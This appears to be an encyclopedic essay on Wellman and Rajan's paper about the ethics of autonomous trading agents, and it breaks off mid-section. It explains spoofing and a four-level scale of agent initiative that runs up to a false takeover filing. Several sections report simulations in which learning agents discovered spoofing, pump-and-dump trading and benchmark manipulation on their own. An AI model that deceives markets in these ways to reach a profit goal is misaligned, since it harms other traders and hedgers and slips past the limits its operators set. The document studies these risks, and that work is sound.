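# Wellman and Rajan on the Ethics of Autonomous Trading Agents

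## The paper, its authors and the markets it describes

The computer scientist Michael P. Wellman and the finance scholar Uday Rajan published *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents* in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2017. An autonomous trading agent is software that decides what orders to place in a market without a human approving each one. Wellman and Rajan argue that more competent agents will be capable of initiative "at wider levels", so ethical and legal boundaries need to be clarified and supported by suitable norms and enforcement. They treat trading as a problem in its own right and as a case study for regulating other kinds of autonomous agents.

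Both authors were professors at the University of Michigan. Wellman (2023) writes in *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking* that he received a doctorate in artificial intelligence from MIT in 1988, spent a period in the US Air Force, and then worked at Michigan for more than thirty years. He researches the intersection of AI and economics, and has served on advisory committees for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research and for FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Rajan was a professor of business administration and chair of finance and real estate, according to the notes for Philosophical Disquisitions' podcast interview with both authors, *Wellman and Rajan on the Ethics of Automated Trading* (2017).

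The article came out of a larger, mostly technical project, "Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System". Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, recommended $200,000 for the project. The project summary starts with the 2008 financial crisis and describes such crises as "information events", which do real damage even though nothing physical breaks, because people and firms change their beliefs about what assets are worth and who can pay their debts. Software was also already making many of the decisions in finance. The researchers planned to simulate markets, search them for weaknesses that AI traders could exploit, and use the results to design market rules and monitoring tools.

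Wellman also had a longer-term motive for the case-study half of the thesis. He told Kumar that experience regulating near-term agents might yield lessons to apply "when the superintelligence comes along".

Wellman and Rajan first brought the paper to a workshop on ethics and AI in New York on 9 July 2016, just before the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI-16). The workshop programme, the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a discussion paper and names Wellman as a member of the programme committee. The abstract in the University of Oxford's *Abstracts, Ethics for AI Workshop, IJCAI-16, New York* matches the published one word for word, so the thesis was in place by the summer of 2016, before most of the experiments that now bear on it.

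Three of the workshop's organisers then edited the special issue of *Minds and Machines* in which the article appeared, one of four papers. In their *Editor's Introduction*, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge agree that trading makes a useful case. Regulators already struggle to separate legitimate innovation from manipulation when humans trade, and AI is entering a field that computers have been changing for years. Their reservation is that Wellman and Rajan take the existing economic and financial order as given, while fast and numerous machines may strain a system enough to expose questions about its underlying values. The editors grant that such questions may lie beyond the article's scope, but the reservation does affect how widely its lessons apply. Financial markets are heavily regulated, and a firm whose agent trades badly can lose a lot of its own money. A field that lacks either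 condition may need different rules.

Researchers still cite the article. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) studies trading software that learns by trial and error to repeat whatever earned it a reward. It cites Wellman and Rajan for the warning that autonomous agents may create new forms of market abuse and strain rules built around human intent.

### Orders, arbitrage and manipulation

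Most modern exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, the market's list of standing offers to buy and sell, with prices and quantities. Traders fill the book with limit orders. A limit order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better. An invented order book for one company's shares might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $30.03 | 500 |
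| Sell | $30.01 | 300 |
| Buy | $29.99 | 200 |
| Buy | $29.98 | 400 |

Nobody trades at this point because the highest bid ($29.99) is below the lowest offer ($30.01). Suppose a trader sends a limit order to buy 400 shares at $30.01. The exchange immediately matches 300 of them with the waiting sell order. The other 100 stay in the book as the new highest bid until a seller accepts the price or the trader cancels. Traders routinely cancel orders because news can quickly make a price outdated. While the bid is in the book, other traders can see it and may read it as a sign of demand, so an order conveys information even if it never leads to a trade.

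A trader who buys a security holds a long position and generally expects to sell it later at a higher price. A trader who expects the price to fall can take a short position by selling shares, usually borrowed ones, and planning to buy them back for less.

Arbitrage aims to profit without betting, by buying the cheaper of two identical or equivalent assets and selling the more expensive one. Kumar gives the example of a stock that trades at $30 in one market and $32 in another. An agent buys at $30, immediately sells at $32, and makes $2. Let *a* be the lowest offer in the first market, *b* the highest bid in the second, and *c* the cost per share of making both trades. The gain per share is *b* − *a* − *c*, and it is available only for as many shares as the smaller of the two orders covers.

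In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, a talk he gave in Berkeley three weeks before the workshop, Wellman (2016) lists several things that can spoil the trade: transaction costs, the cost of transport and storage, execution risk, and doubt about what counts as the "same" asset. If fees come to 50 cents a share on each side, half of the $2 is gone. Execution risk is the danger that only one of the two trades goes through. If an agent buys at $30 and then finds that someone has cancelled the $32 bid, it is left with a long position instead of an arbitrage, and if the best remaining bid is $29, it can get out only at a loss. Doubt about the "same" asset arises with, for example, a fund that tracks a share index and the shares that make up the index. They should be worth about the same, but they are different things to own, and a gap between their prices may reflect a real difference and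 never close.

When arbitrage works, it also benefits others. Buying in the cheaper market raises the price there and selling in the more expensive one lowers it, so the two prices converge. The benefit is limited, however, because both prices can still be wrong after they converge. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat, in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, ran twin laboratory markets for related assets and added several kinds of arbitrage robot. The robots differed in speed and in whether they posted standing orders for others to trade against or only took existing orders. Every kind brought the two markets' prices closer together, but only the robots that posted standing orders also moved prices towards the assets' fundamental value.

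Market manipulation is conduct intended to deceive other investors by controlling or artificially affecting prices. Wellman took this definition from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, and his definition of spoofing from the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis. Spoofing is placing orders "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", usually to mislead other traders about supply or demand. In the order book above, a spoofer who wants to buy cheaply might post an offer to sell 5,000 shares at $30.03. Other sellers see what looks like a large increase in supply and lower their prices. The spoofer then buys from them and withdraws the large order.

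A market maker, a trader who keeps both buy and sell orders standing in the book, may cancel a large order for good reasons. A spoofer's cancellation can look the same in the exchange's records, but the spoofer had a different intention when placing the order. Both definitions rest on that intention, which makes them awkward to apply when the trader is a program, and more so if the program came to the tactic unprompted. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated trader did this with profit as its only goal.

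### Speed, autonomy and scale

In the 2016 talk, Wellman named speed and precision, autonomy, and scalability as the three features that set trading algorithms apart from human traders. Each of these features removes a point at which a person could have stepped in.

He illustrates speed with a trader in New York who splits a large order among several exchanges. The first piece reaches the BATS exchange in Weehawken, New Jersey. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers react in tiny fractions of a second, see it and race to the New York Stock Exchange's computers in Mahwah and Nasdaq's in Carteret to trade before the remaining pieces arrive. They have about 200 microseconds, or one five-thousandth of a second. Finance scholars call profiting from such a head start latency arbitrage. No supervisor can approve or veto an order that quickly, so human control has to take the form of limits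 set beforehand and reviews afterwards. As Boddington and colleagues observe, the pace of human thought used to slow the system down, and the law developed around traders who were limited by that pace.

Reviews after the fact are also hard, because specialists who have the data can still disagree about whether interacting algorithms caused an event. In the talk, Wellman mentioned work by Johnson and colleagues, who counted 18,520 abrupt price moves over five years, all too fast for a human to respond to, and argued that interacting algorithms must have caused them. He also presented a rival explanation from Golub and colleagues, who pointed to a special type of order that lets a trader bypass the usual routing to the best available price.

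Autonomy, in the talk's sense, means that an algorithm applies its programmed or learned models to circumstances that its designers may not have anticipated. Designers only partly control the methods of learning systems, which may find ways of making money that, in Kumar's summary, "their programmers never intended". In another paper in the special issue, Mario Verdicchio and Deborah Johnson argued that the word "autonomy" misleads people into crediting machines with human autonomy, when a system's autonomy is a matter of degree that depends on how much human intervention it requires and how widely it operates. A trading agent, for example, may not need approval for individual orders but may still be limited to one security or a small position. How much control a firm gives up depends on those limits as much as on the missing approval.

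Scalability means that a trading method is easy to copy. A firm can run the same method on thousands of securities and on exchanges around the world, which no human trader could do, but any flaw in the method is copied too. Copies also tend to act together. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in a speech that AI agents which respond in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). Differences among human traders give some protection against this, because they seldom all reach the same conclusion in the same second.

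The features compound one another. In 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because faulty software sent orders faster than its staff could work out how to stop it. Breeden doubts that it will be realistic to keep a human in the loop for every action an agent takes, and it was already unrealistic at the speeds Wellman described.

### Benefits and prevalence

None of this makes automated trading bad on balance. *Algo Trading Experiment*, a laboratory study of its effects, cites many earlier studies that found it improved liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) and price discovery (how trading brings prices into line with what people know). It also describes sceptics' concerns about manipulative algorithms, a wasteful race for speed, and liquidity that disappears at bad moments, as in a flash crash, when prices collapse and recover within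 minutes. The economist Joseph Stiglitz also doubts that high-frequency trading has much social value.

Wellman's own research suggests that the effects of algorithmic trading depend on the market and the practice. In thin markets, where buyers and sellers arrive rarely, his group found that algorithmic market makers improve efficiency and can benefit people who trade to invest, particularly if the market makers compete with one another. In thick markets, they can extract surplus from investors. A plausible reason is that buyers and sellers in a busy market would soon have found each other anyway, so the market maker adds little but still takes a margin. Wellman is more critical of latency arbitrage, which he says takes profit from trades that would have happened without it. He told the senators that the aim of the research was to distinguish such cases, not to judge algorithmic trading as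 a whole.

In 2016 Kumar put the algorithms' share of US equity trading at "over half". Official figures since then are mostly higher. Staff at the US futures regulator studied 30 futures contracts from 2013 to 2018 (CFTC 2019), and Gizmodo reported that livestock was the only group in which computers handled less than 70 percent of trades. Australia's markets regulator, ASIC (2025), put the algorithmic share at about 85 percent of trading in listed equities and 94 percent in futures on the country's main share index, the SPI 200. In futures on three-year Treasury bonds it was only 46 percent, so automation is still uneven even within one country.

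These figures count every sort of algorithm, from programs that only split a fund manager's order into small pieces to programs that choose what to buy. Wellman conceded in 2023 that algorithmic trading need not involve AI, and that outsiders cannot measure how much of it does because trading firms guard their methods closely. He was still confident that cutting-edge AI was pervasive in trading, based on hiring, technology spending and occasional leaks. European regulators work from a similar assumption. In a February 2026 briefing for national supervisors, ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading.

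Breeden sounded more cautious in June 2026, saying that trading firms for now use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. The two accounts are compatible if Breeden meant the newer agents that plan and carry out whole chains of actions, and Wellman meant the machine-learned strategies that firms have used for years.

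## An arbitrage agent and four levels of initiative

Wellman and Rajan build their argument around one kind of autonomous trading agent, which looks for arbitrage opportunities and trades on them. Wellman called it Arb-Bot in his 2016 talk. Hardly anyone objects to simple arbitrage. It is a good starting point for an ethical argument because nobody can blame later misconduct on a wicked goal.

### How the agent finds a trade

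When the two authors explained the agent in their podcast interview, they used index securities, according to the notes from Philosophical Disquisitions. An index fund should cost about as much as the basket of shares behind it. Take an invented fund, for illustration only, in which each fund share stands for two shares of company A and one share each of companies B and C:

| Security | Number per fund share | Highest bid | Lowest offer |
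|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | – | $100.60 | $100.64 |
| Company A | 2 | $29.99 | $30.01 |
| Company B | 1 | $24.98 | $25.02 |
| Company C | 1 | $14.99 | $15.01 |

The agent checks the gap in both directions. It could buy the parts for 2 × $30.01 + $25.02 + $15.01 = $100.05 and sell the fund for $100.60, gaining 55 cents, or 35 cents if fees are 20 cents. Buying the fund for $100.64 and selling the parts for $99.95 would lose 69 cents before fees, so the agent buys the parts and sells the fund. In general, let *F* be the highest bid for the fund, *nᵢ* the number of shares of company *i* behind each fund share, *aᵢ* the lowest offer for those shares, and *c* the costs. The agent trades when the gain per fund share, *F* − Σ*nᵢaᵢ* − *c*, is above zero.

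If sellers offer only 300 shares of company A at $30.01, the agent can make the trade 150 times at most, for a total profit of $52.50. No one would pay a person to watch four prices all day for that, but a program can watch thousands of funds at once. The agent also has to complete four trades together, and execution risk grows with the number of parts. After the trades, it still owns the parts and is short of the fund. Large firms that deal directly with the fund's issuer can often exchange the parts for fund shares, but anyone else has to wait for the prices to converge.

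The agent also needs a way to identify which things ought to cost the same. Wellman listed two ways, machine learning and reasoning from the descriptions of securities. A note in the 2017 article mentions a strict version of the reasoning approach by the researcher Schuldenzucker. This method expresses financial contracts in formal logic and uses a theorem-proving program to work out which price relationships must hold if no arbitrage exists. Any market prices that violate those relationships are then an opportunity.

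Machine learning can find relationships that nobody has written down, but a pattern in past prices may not be backed by a contract and can break without warning. Unlike the logical method, machine learning can also let an agent learn from the effects of its own orders, some of which move prices.

### Four levels, one goal

In the talk, Wellman set out four levels of initiative. Everything described so far belongs to level 1, passive search, where the agent takes prices as given.

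At level 2 the agent deliberately moves prices to enlarge an opportunity, for example by spoofing. It might post large sell orders for company A that it intends to cancel, alarming other sellers into cutting their lowest offer from $30.01 to $29.80. The basket would then cost $99.63, and the gain per fund share would rise from 35 cents to 77. The extra gain depends on the fund's price lagging behind, and would vanish if bidders for the fund lowered their price by the same 42 cents.

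An agent can also profit from moving prices without placing orders that it means to cancel. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* describes "dynamic arbitrage", in which a trader buys and sells over time, ends up holding nothing, and expects a profit purely from the effect of its trades on the price. This can happen if, for example, many small purchases raise the price more than a single large sale lowers it. The practice is harder to classify than spoofing because every order is genuine.

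At level 3 the agent creates new arbitrage opportunities. Wellman gave two methods, introducing new financial instruments and deliberately fragmenting markets. A firm might launch a second fund that tracks nearly the same shares as the first, or arrange for a security to trade in more venues. Each addition creates more pairs of prices that can diverge, from three pairs with three venues to forty-five with ten. Much of this is ordinary business, since financial firms already design securities partly to profit from trading them. Kumar describes a more sinister version, in which agents put artificial items on the market to mislead other traders.

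Fragmentation can do harm even when nobody is misled. In *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, a simulation study from Wellman's research group, a single security traded on two exchanges. Ordinary traders saw price quotes after a delay, while an infinitely fast arbitrageur profited whenever the two markets diverged. The split market and the arbitrageur reduced the traders' total gains and hurt liquidity. An agent that fragmented a market on purpose would create the conditions that make this kind of arbitrage profitable.

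Level 4 is malicious subversion of markets. Kumar's example is an agent that hacks accounts to report false events. Wellman and Rajan cite a similar case that involved no AI. On 14 May 2015 a firm calling itself PTG Capital Partners offered to buy the cosmetics company Avon for $18.75 a share, a premium of 181 percent, and Avon's shares jumped 20 percent, according to Fox Business' *SEC Sues Over Alleged Hoax Avon Buyout Bid*. The offer appeared on EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings. It was full of typing errors and came from a firm that no one had heard of, according to Business Insider's *The SEC has filed a lawsuit over that bizarre, typo-filled Avon buyout*.

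The premium implies a previous price of about $6.67. If traders had believed the offer, they would have bid the shares up to near $18.75, so most of them evidently doubted it. The forgery was poor, but it still moved a large company's share price by a fifth.

Within three weeks, the SEC obtained a court order freezing two accounts that held about $2 million. It accused a Bulgarian man named Nedko Nedev and several firms of running the hoax and similar ones involving two other companies. The SEC estimated the extra profit on Avon at only about $5,000, according to Securities Lawyer 101. Prosecutors later indicted Nedev over the same conduct. In March 2020 the court entered a default judgment against him in the civil case, and the SEC dropped PTG Capital Partners from the suit because no such firm existed.

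A modern language model can write a takeover notice without typing errors. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) examines trading agents that use such models to sway market sentiment.

At all four levels, the agent chooses the available action with the highest expected profit. Each level adds actions to those of the level before, so an agent that can spoof can still do ordinary arbitrage. The best action at a higher level is therefore at least as profitable as the best at a lower level, and often more profitable. An agent that pursues only profit will spoof, without any change in its goal, whenever spoofing is more profitable than the honest trades available. Fines change this only if the agent includes them in its calculation.

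At each higher level, the agent treats less of the world as fixed. A level 1 agent takes prices as given. At level 2 it can influence prices, at level 3 also the structure of the market, and at level 4 also people's beliefs about events outside the market. Greater competence pushes agents toward the higher levels, because an agent that predicts the effects of its actions more accurately has more ways to profit from them. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes simulations in which learning algorithms found ways to collude with one another and to manipulate prices for profit.

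### Where wrongdoing begins

Deception looks like a better test than harm alone for where to draw the line. Latency arbitrage can do harm but belongs to level 1, and investors are glad to have some level 3 products. Spoofing, misleading products and the Avon hoax all involve deception, and US rules already forbid "manipulative and deceptive devices". But scholars disagree about whether deceiving other traders is wrong at all.

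Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet (2016), in *The Mysterious Ethics of High-Frequency Trading*, doubt that rules against deception improve markets. They define a game as fair if everyone who knew the rules would still choose to play. Bluffing in poker is fair by this definition, but playing with a secretly marked deck is not. They argue that a spoof resembles a bluff. A limit order is an instruction, so it cannot be true or false, and the spoofer is gambling that nobody will accept it before it is cancelled.

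The rest of their case is about consequences. A program that falls for spoofs loses money, so its owner has to improve it or withdraw it. Cooper and his co-authors call this process "quality arbitrage" and expect it to leave the market with more robust programs, which matters because easily fooled ones could make a panic worse. A ban on spoofing would protect the easily fooled programs. It would also threaten honest market makers who cancel orders often. To prove its innocence, such a firm might have to reveal a valuable strategy, so it might prefer to plead guilty and pay the penalty.

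Wellman and Rajan acknowledge the objection that burglary also encourages people to buy better locks. They answer that high-frequency traders supply liquidity and so, overall, make markets work better. They also argue that slower traders have no special grievance, because they enter the market freely and so consent to its rules. Slower traders also practise deception themselves when they split a large order into small pieces to hide its size, a tactic called iceberging that nobody treats as misconduct.

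The philosopher Gil Hersch, in *You Can Bluff but You Should Not Spoof*, replies to these arguments in turn. He argues that taking part in an activity does not mean accepting everything that happens in it. A person who moves to a high-crime neighbourhood because it is the only affordable place near work has not consented to being robbed. Novice traders may not even know that some of the orders they see are fake. The consent argument would also excuse dark pools (private venues that hide their orders from the public), because traders know about them just as they know about spoofing, yet Cooper and his co-authors condemn dark pools as unfair.

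Hersch says their burglary comparison uses the wrong groups. Hersch likens high-frequency traders to computer programmers, and spoofers to the programmers who hack. The benefits of programming to society are no reason to tolerate hacking.

Hersch argues that a trader who hides the size of an order, a practice called iceberging, is protecting private information, whereas a spoofer corrupts public information that everyone relies on. This reply is weaker than the others, because the spoofer's intentions are also private and an iceberg order also creates a false impression of demand in the public order book. A stronger distinction is that every share an iceberger displays is actually for sale.

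Hersch's own argument against spoofing is based on the purpose of markets. Futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price fixed now, let a farmer or a steel buyer hedge against a change in price. Hedgers could trade only with one another, but they would often wait a long time for someone who wanted the opposite side. Speculators shorten the wait by taking that side. They use the order book to judge supply and demand, and if they know that some orders are fake but not which ones, the book becomes less useful to them and they provide less liquidity. Hedging then costs more, and businesses invest less. Bluffing in poker does no comparable damage because poker doesn't serve such a purpose. Hersch concludes that spoofing is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it, which other reasons might outweigh.

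Another weakness of the comparison with poker is that it fits autonomous trading agents worse than it fits people. Cooper and colleagues write in a footnote that before electronic trading, a trader who tried to spoof had to honour the offer or be driven from the exchange. A poker player who bluffs is in the same position, since the chips stay on the table when an opponent calls. A fast program can usually withdraw its order before anyone accepts it, and the faster it is, the less it risks.

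Much still depends on whether spoofing makes markets work better or worse. Cooper and his co-authors concede that they lack conclusive evidence and argue from theory. Later work favours Hersch. *The Agentic Regulator* reviews several studies and concludes that spoofing by trading agents makes markets less efficient, hampers price discovery and increases volatility. The studies are largely simulations and do not settle whether markets would become more robust after many years of exposure to spoofing. *Ethics for Automated Financial Markets*, a later handbook chapter, still holds that lightly regulated trading systems will evolve towards effective markets.

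The main disagreement is over level 2. Even the permissive view sets limits that an autonomous agent could easily break. Cooper and his co-authors would allow a trading strategy only if it is prudent, does not block other traders from adding information to prices, and does not bypass transparent price discovery. They define prudence as staying within expected statistical limits, with live monitoring to contain the strategy when it exceeds them. An agent that discovered spoofing on its own would probably fail the prudence test, whatever one thinks of spoofing by a firm that planned it. Fragmenting a market by moving trades into dark pools would fail the transparency test. The argument about limit orders does not excuse the Avon hoax, because a takeover filing does make a statement, and this one was false.

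### Trading as a test case for AI control

The AI control problem is how to keep a capable AI system within limits people have set. Wellman hopes that trading agents will prepare people for superintelligence. They can do so only if they already pose a version of this problem and the lessons carry over to other systems.

The case for the first is good. Wellman told senators in 2023 that algorithmic trading was the first widespread use of autonomous agents in a high-stakes, economically significant field. The four levels also describe a problem that has little to do with finance. If a designer sets a goal and leaves the means open, the agent may pursue it in ways nobody wanted, and the risk grows with the agent's competence. Markets are convenient for studying this because profit is easy to measure, exchanges keep detailed records of orders, and researchers can let an agent misbehave in a simulated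 market without costing anyone money.

Some of those conveniences are reasons to doubt that the lessons will carry over, since few other fields have a single measure of success or such complete records. Boddington and colleagues' reservation about taking the existing financial order for granted also applies here, because a scale that begins with passive arbitrage treats passive arbitrage in today's markets as innocent. Someone who thinks racing for microseconds does society no good would say the trouble starts at level 1. Finance at least has an agreed starting point from its long history of regulation. Anyone drawing up similar levels for an agent that gives medical advice or runs a political campaign would first have to argue for one. The warning about widening an agent's means applies in those fields too, but the lines drawn in finance may not.

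Another doubt is about the word "initiative" itself. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, warn that talk of autonomous machines causes "sociotechnical blindness", a failure to see the part that people play at every stage of design and use. Their example is a program that buys shares in whichever company best meets fixed criteria. When two companies tie, one version of the program asks its user to choose, while another settles the tie itself, perhaps by alphabetical order or a random number. The second version is more autonomous only in the sense that it settles its course of action while running, from the data it receives, without asking anyone, and its designers chose to build it that way. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that an "AI system" should mean the program together with the people and institutions around it.

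Each step up the four levels also needs human decisions. Somebody gives the agent permission to place and cancel orders in bulk, an exchange agrees to list a new fund, and somebody runs a database that accepts a takeover bid from a company that does not exist. A description that mentions only the agent's growing initiative leaves out these points at which people can refuse.

The argument is weaker for programs that learn. In the tie-breaking example the designers wrote down every criterion, so anyone with the code and the data could predict the choice, apart from the random number. A firm that trains an agent to make a profit decides what access to give it, but may not know which tactics it will find. Johnson and Verdicchio are also sceptical of disaster scenarios in which, as Boddington and her co-editors put it, a superintelligence has "almost magical powers" to act without human cooperation.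 The Avon case suggests that cooperation can be easy to get, since the people who bought shares at the inflated price unknowingly helped the hoax to succeed.

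## Spoofing, and agents that learn to mislead

Wellman's main example of level 2 was the work of a human. In 2011 Michael Coscia, a commodities trader with 25 years' experience, designed a program to trade oil futures on the exchange ICE Futures Europe. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) records one round of the program's orders in Brent crude, with prices in dollars per barrel and quantities in lots, the contract's standard unit:

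| Milliseconds | Coscia's program | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bids for 17 lots | 115.86 |
| 23–231 | Offers 122, 85 and 54 lots for sale | 115.89, 115.88, 115.87 |
| 232–234 | Buys 17 lots | 115.86 |
| 257–265 | Cancels the offers, 261 lots in all | |
| 294 | Offers 17 lots for sale | 115.88 |
| 316–550 | Bids for 99, 88 and 122 lots | 115.82, 115.83, 115.86 |
| 579 | Sells 17 lots | 115.88 |
| 593–609 | Cancels the bids, 309 lots in all | |

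The FCA puts the profit at $340, which matches a gain of two cents a barrel on 17 lots if a lot is 1,000 barrels.

When the round began, the lowest offer in the market was 115.88, two cents above Coscia's bid of 115.86. His three large offers then made up between 84 and 89 percent of all sell orders near the best price, according to the FCA's *Animated example of Mr Coscia's trading*. Many trading programs compare the two sides of the order book to predict the next price move, and so much supply suggests a fall. A seller who expects a fall does better to accept Coscia's bid immediately than to wait for 115.88. The FCA concluded that the traders most likely to deal with Coscia were themselves using automated systems.

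Coscia took little risk with the large orders. Other traders completely filled 44.5 percent of his small Brent orders but only 0.1 percent of his large ones, and they filled 3.5 percent of the large ones at least in part. If anyone took part of a large order, the program cancelled the rest. Over six weeks the method made $279,920 before transaction costs, although it lost money in one of the three products he traded. At least one significant firm left the exchange because of the method. The FCA fined Coscia $903,176, and the National Law Review reports that he later received a three-year prison sentence in the United States.

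### How reward alone could lead there

Coscia devised the deception and wrote it into his program. In 2016 Wellman still listed it as an open question whether software could learn manipulation strategies automatically. In their 2017 article, Wellman and Rajan write that a trading agent "may learn to generate signals that effectively mislead", particularly if it learns from real or simulated observations (quoted in King, Aggarwal and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, 2019).

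Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, shows how this could happen. The agent keeps a table with a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it receives a reward *r*, finds itself in a new situation *s*′, and updates the score:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *α* weights new experience and *γ* weights future rewards. The last term is the score of the best action available in the new situation, so a later profit raises the scores of the earlier steps that led to it. The agent mostly picks the highest-scoring action but sometimes tries others, usually less often as training goes on.

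Suppose an agent owns some shares and could sell them now for a profit of $10. Instead, it happens to post several bids just below the market, which costs $1 in fees. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids, and the agent sells for a profit of $30. If *γ* is close to 1, repeated experience moves the score for posting the bids towards $29, well above the $10 for selling at once. Cancelling the leftover bids also earns a high score, because otherwise the agent might have to buy shares at a poor price. The agent has learned to spoof, though its table has no entry for deception or for what other traders believe.

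This argument assumes that the false bids move the price and that the agent tries the right sequence often enough to learn from it. Researchers have tested both assumptions in simulated markets. Determining whether agents do the same in real markets requires separate evidence.

### When spoofing pays

Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, wrote a spoofer by hand to find out when spoofing works. They simulated a market for one security, with 28 or 65 ordinary traders who each received a noisy estimate of its value. Some traders set their prices from that estimate and ignored the order book. Others also used the success of recent orders to estimate the chance that an order at a given price would be accepted. The spoofer kept a bid for 200 units just below the best bid. Wang and Wellman assumed it could react infinitely fast, so nobody could accept the false order.

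The false demand raised prices in every market where some traders read the order book, and had no effect where none did. The price rise was larger on average with 28 traders than with 65, possibly because traders in a thin market have less information to weigh against the false signal.

To measure the profit from spoofing, Wang and Wellman added a trader that bought below the security's long-run average value and sold above it. Spoofing raised its average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger one. The gains were consistent but small, at about 2 and 9 percent. A real spoofer would also risk someone accepting the false order.

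Wang and Wellman then let the ordinary traders switch strategies until none could expect to gain by switching. Fewer traders read the order book, but in most settings some still did, because it remained useful despite the false orders. This is evidence against Cooper and colleagues' view that spoofing would leave the market with programs that are hard to fool, but it is limited because the traders could choose from only eleven fixed strategies. In early trials, traders using a modified strategy that gave more weight to recent orders seemed harder to fool, since a spoofer's frequent cancellations then counted as failed orders.

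### What agents find on their own

In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave a simulated trader ready-made manipulative actions, fixed their effects in advance, and calculated the best policy. Spoofing was often optimal until they raised its cost from 1 to 4.53 to represent a fine, which shows that a large enough penalty can remove the incentive. King and colleagues cite the experiment as one in which an agent discovered spoofing by exploring, but the trader did not have to invent anything.

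In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) ran a much better test. A Q-learning agent traded in a simulated market with 1,000 ordinary traders and ten high-frequency traders that predicted prices from the order book. It could buy or sell immediately, bid slightly below the market, cancel its bids, or wait. Its reward was the profit on completed trades minus a small fee for each request to the exchange, and nothing steered it towards spoofing.

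A restricted version that could neither place low bids nor cancel orders earned $405 a day on average. The full version earned $61,764 with low bids of 2,500 shares, and $120,997 with bids of 1,500. Most of the money came from the high-frequency traders. Byrd also trained a detector on the behaviour of a hand-written spoofer. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average scores were 0.755 for the full version, 0.842 for a program with fixed spoofing rules, and almost exactly 0 for the restricted version.

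The agent therefore assembled the spoofing sequence itself, from actions that honest traders also use. But Byrd had chosen those actions and the size of the low bids, which made the sequence easier to find. The difference in profit also overstates the gain from deception, because the restricted agent lacked some honest options too. The full agent occasionally had catastrophic losses, which Byrd suspects happened when other traders accepted its false bids.

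An agent may also have a reason to manipulate a price even if it loses money on the trades. Many contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a reference price calculated from trading in some market. Suppose an agent's owner holds a contract that pays $10,000 for every dollar the benchmark rises. If the agent overpays by $200 on its purchases and this raises the benchmark by five cents, the contract gains $500 and the owner is $300 better off. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated this kind of manipulation, using both simple strategies and strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of scores. The manipulator earned less in the market but significantly more from its benchmark-linked holdings. Those harmed include people who hold the opposite side of such contracts and may never trade in that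 market.

The July 2026 paper *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* tested whether an agent could learn dynamic arbitrage, which needs no false orders. In its simulated market, an order of size *v* permanently moves the price by *θ*|*v*|^*δ*, up for a purchase and down for a sale, with *δ* set to 0.1. Twenty purchases of one unit each therefore raise the price by 20*θ*, while one sale of 20 units lowers it by about 1.35*θ*. Each order also has a temporary cost that grows with its size, so an agent that trades too heavily loses money.

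The agent could see only its holdings, the time and the price. It practised for 500 rounds of 21 steps and had to end each round with no holdings. It learned to buy during the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last, a pattern known as pump-and-dump. The researchers compared it with a conventional method that knew the correct formula but had to estimate the formula's parameters from past orders. The table gives the average profit per round in ten-thousandths of a unit of cash:

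| Volatility of the price | Learning agent | Conventional method, 500 orders | Conventional method, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
| 0.003 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 |

At the two lower levels of volatility, the agent's profit was statistically significant. At a volatility of 0.003, it even beat the conventional method when that method had ten times as much data. But the researchers based the highest level on real price movements in Microsoft shares, and there the agent's profit was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same was true for a trader who knew the formula exactly, because random price changes were much larger than the gain.

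The experiment's setup also helped the agent, so "discover" overstates what it did. The reward formula printed in the paper is *S*ₜ*v*ₜ − *κv*ₜ², where *S*ₜ is the price, *v*ₜ the amount bought and *κ* the temporary cost. Because the first term is positive for purchases and negative for sales, the formula favours buying at each step. The researchers link the agent's buying to this formula, and when they reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold instead. Buying for 20 steps and then having to sell everything is already most of a pump-and-dump. Byrd's older experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can find manipulation unprompted.

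### Several agents together

Learning agents can also distort a market without sending a false signal. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied speculators who have information about an asset's value. Each can make more money now by trading heavily on that information, but heavy trading moves the price and reduces all the speculators' profits. The researchers simulated a market with Q-learning agents as the speculators, along with a market maker, traders who bought and sold at random, and long-term investors who ignored news.

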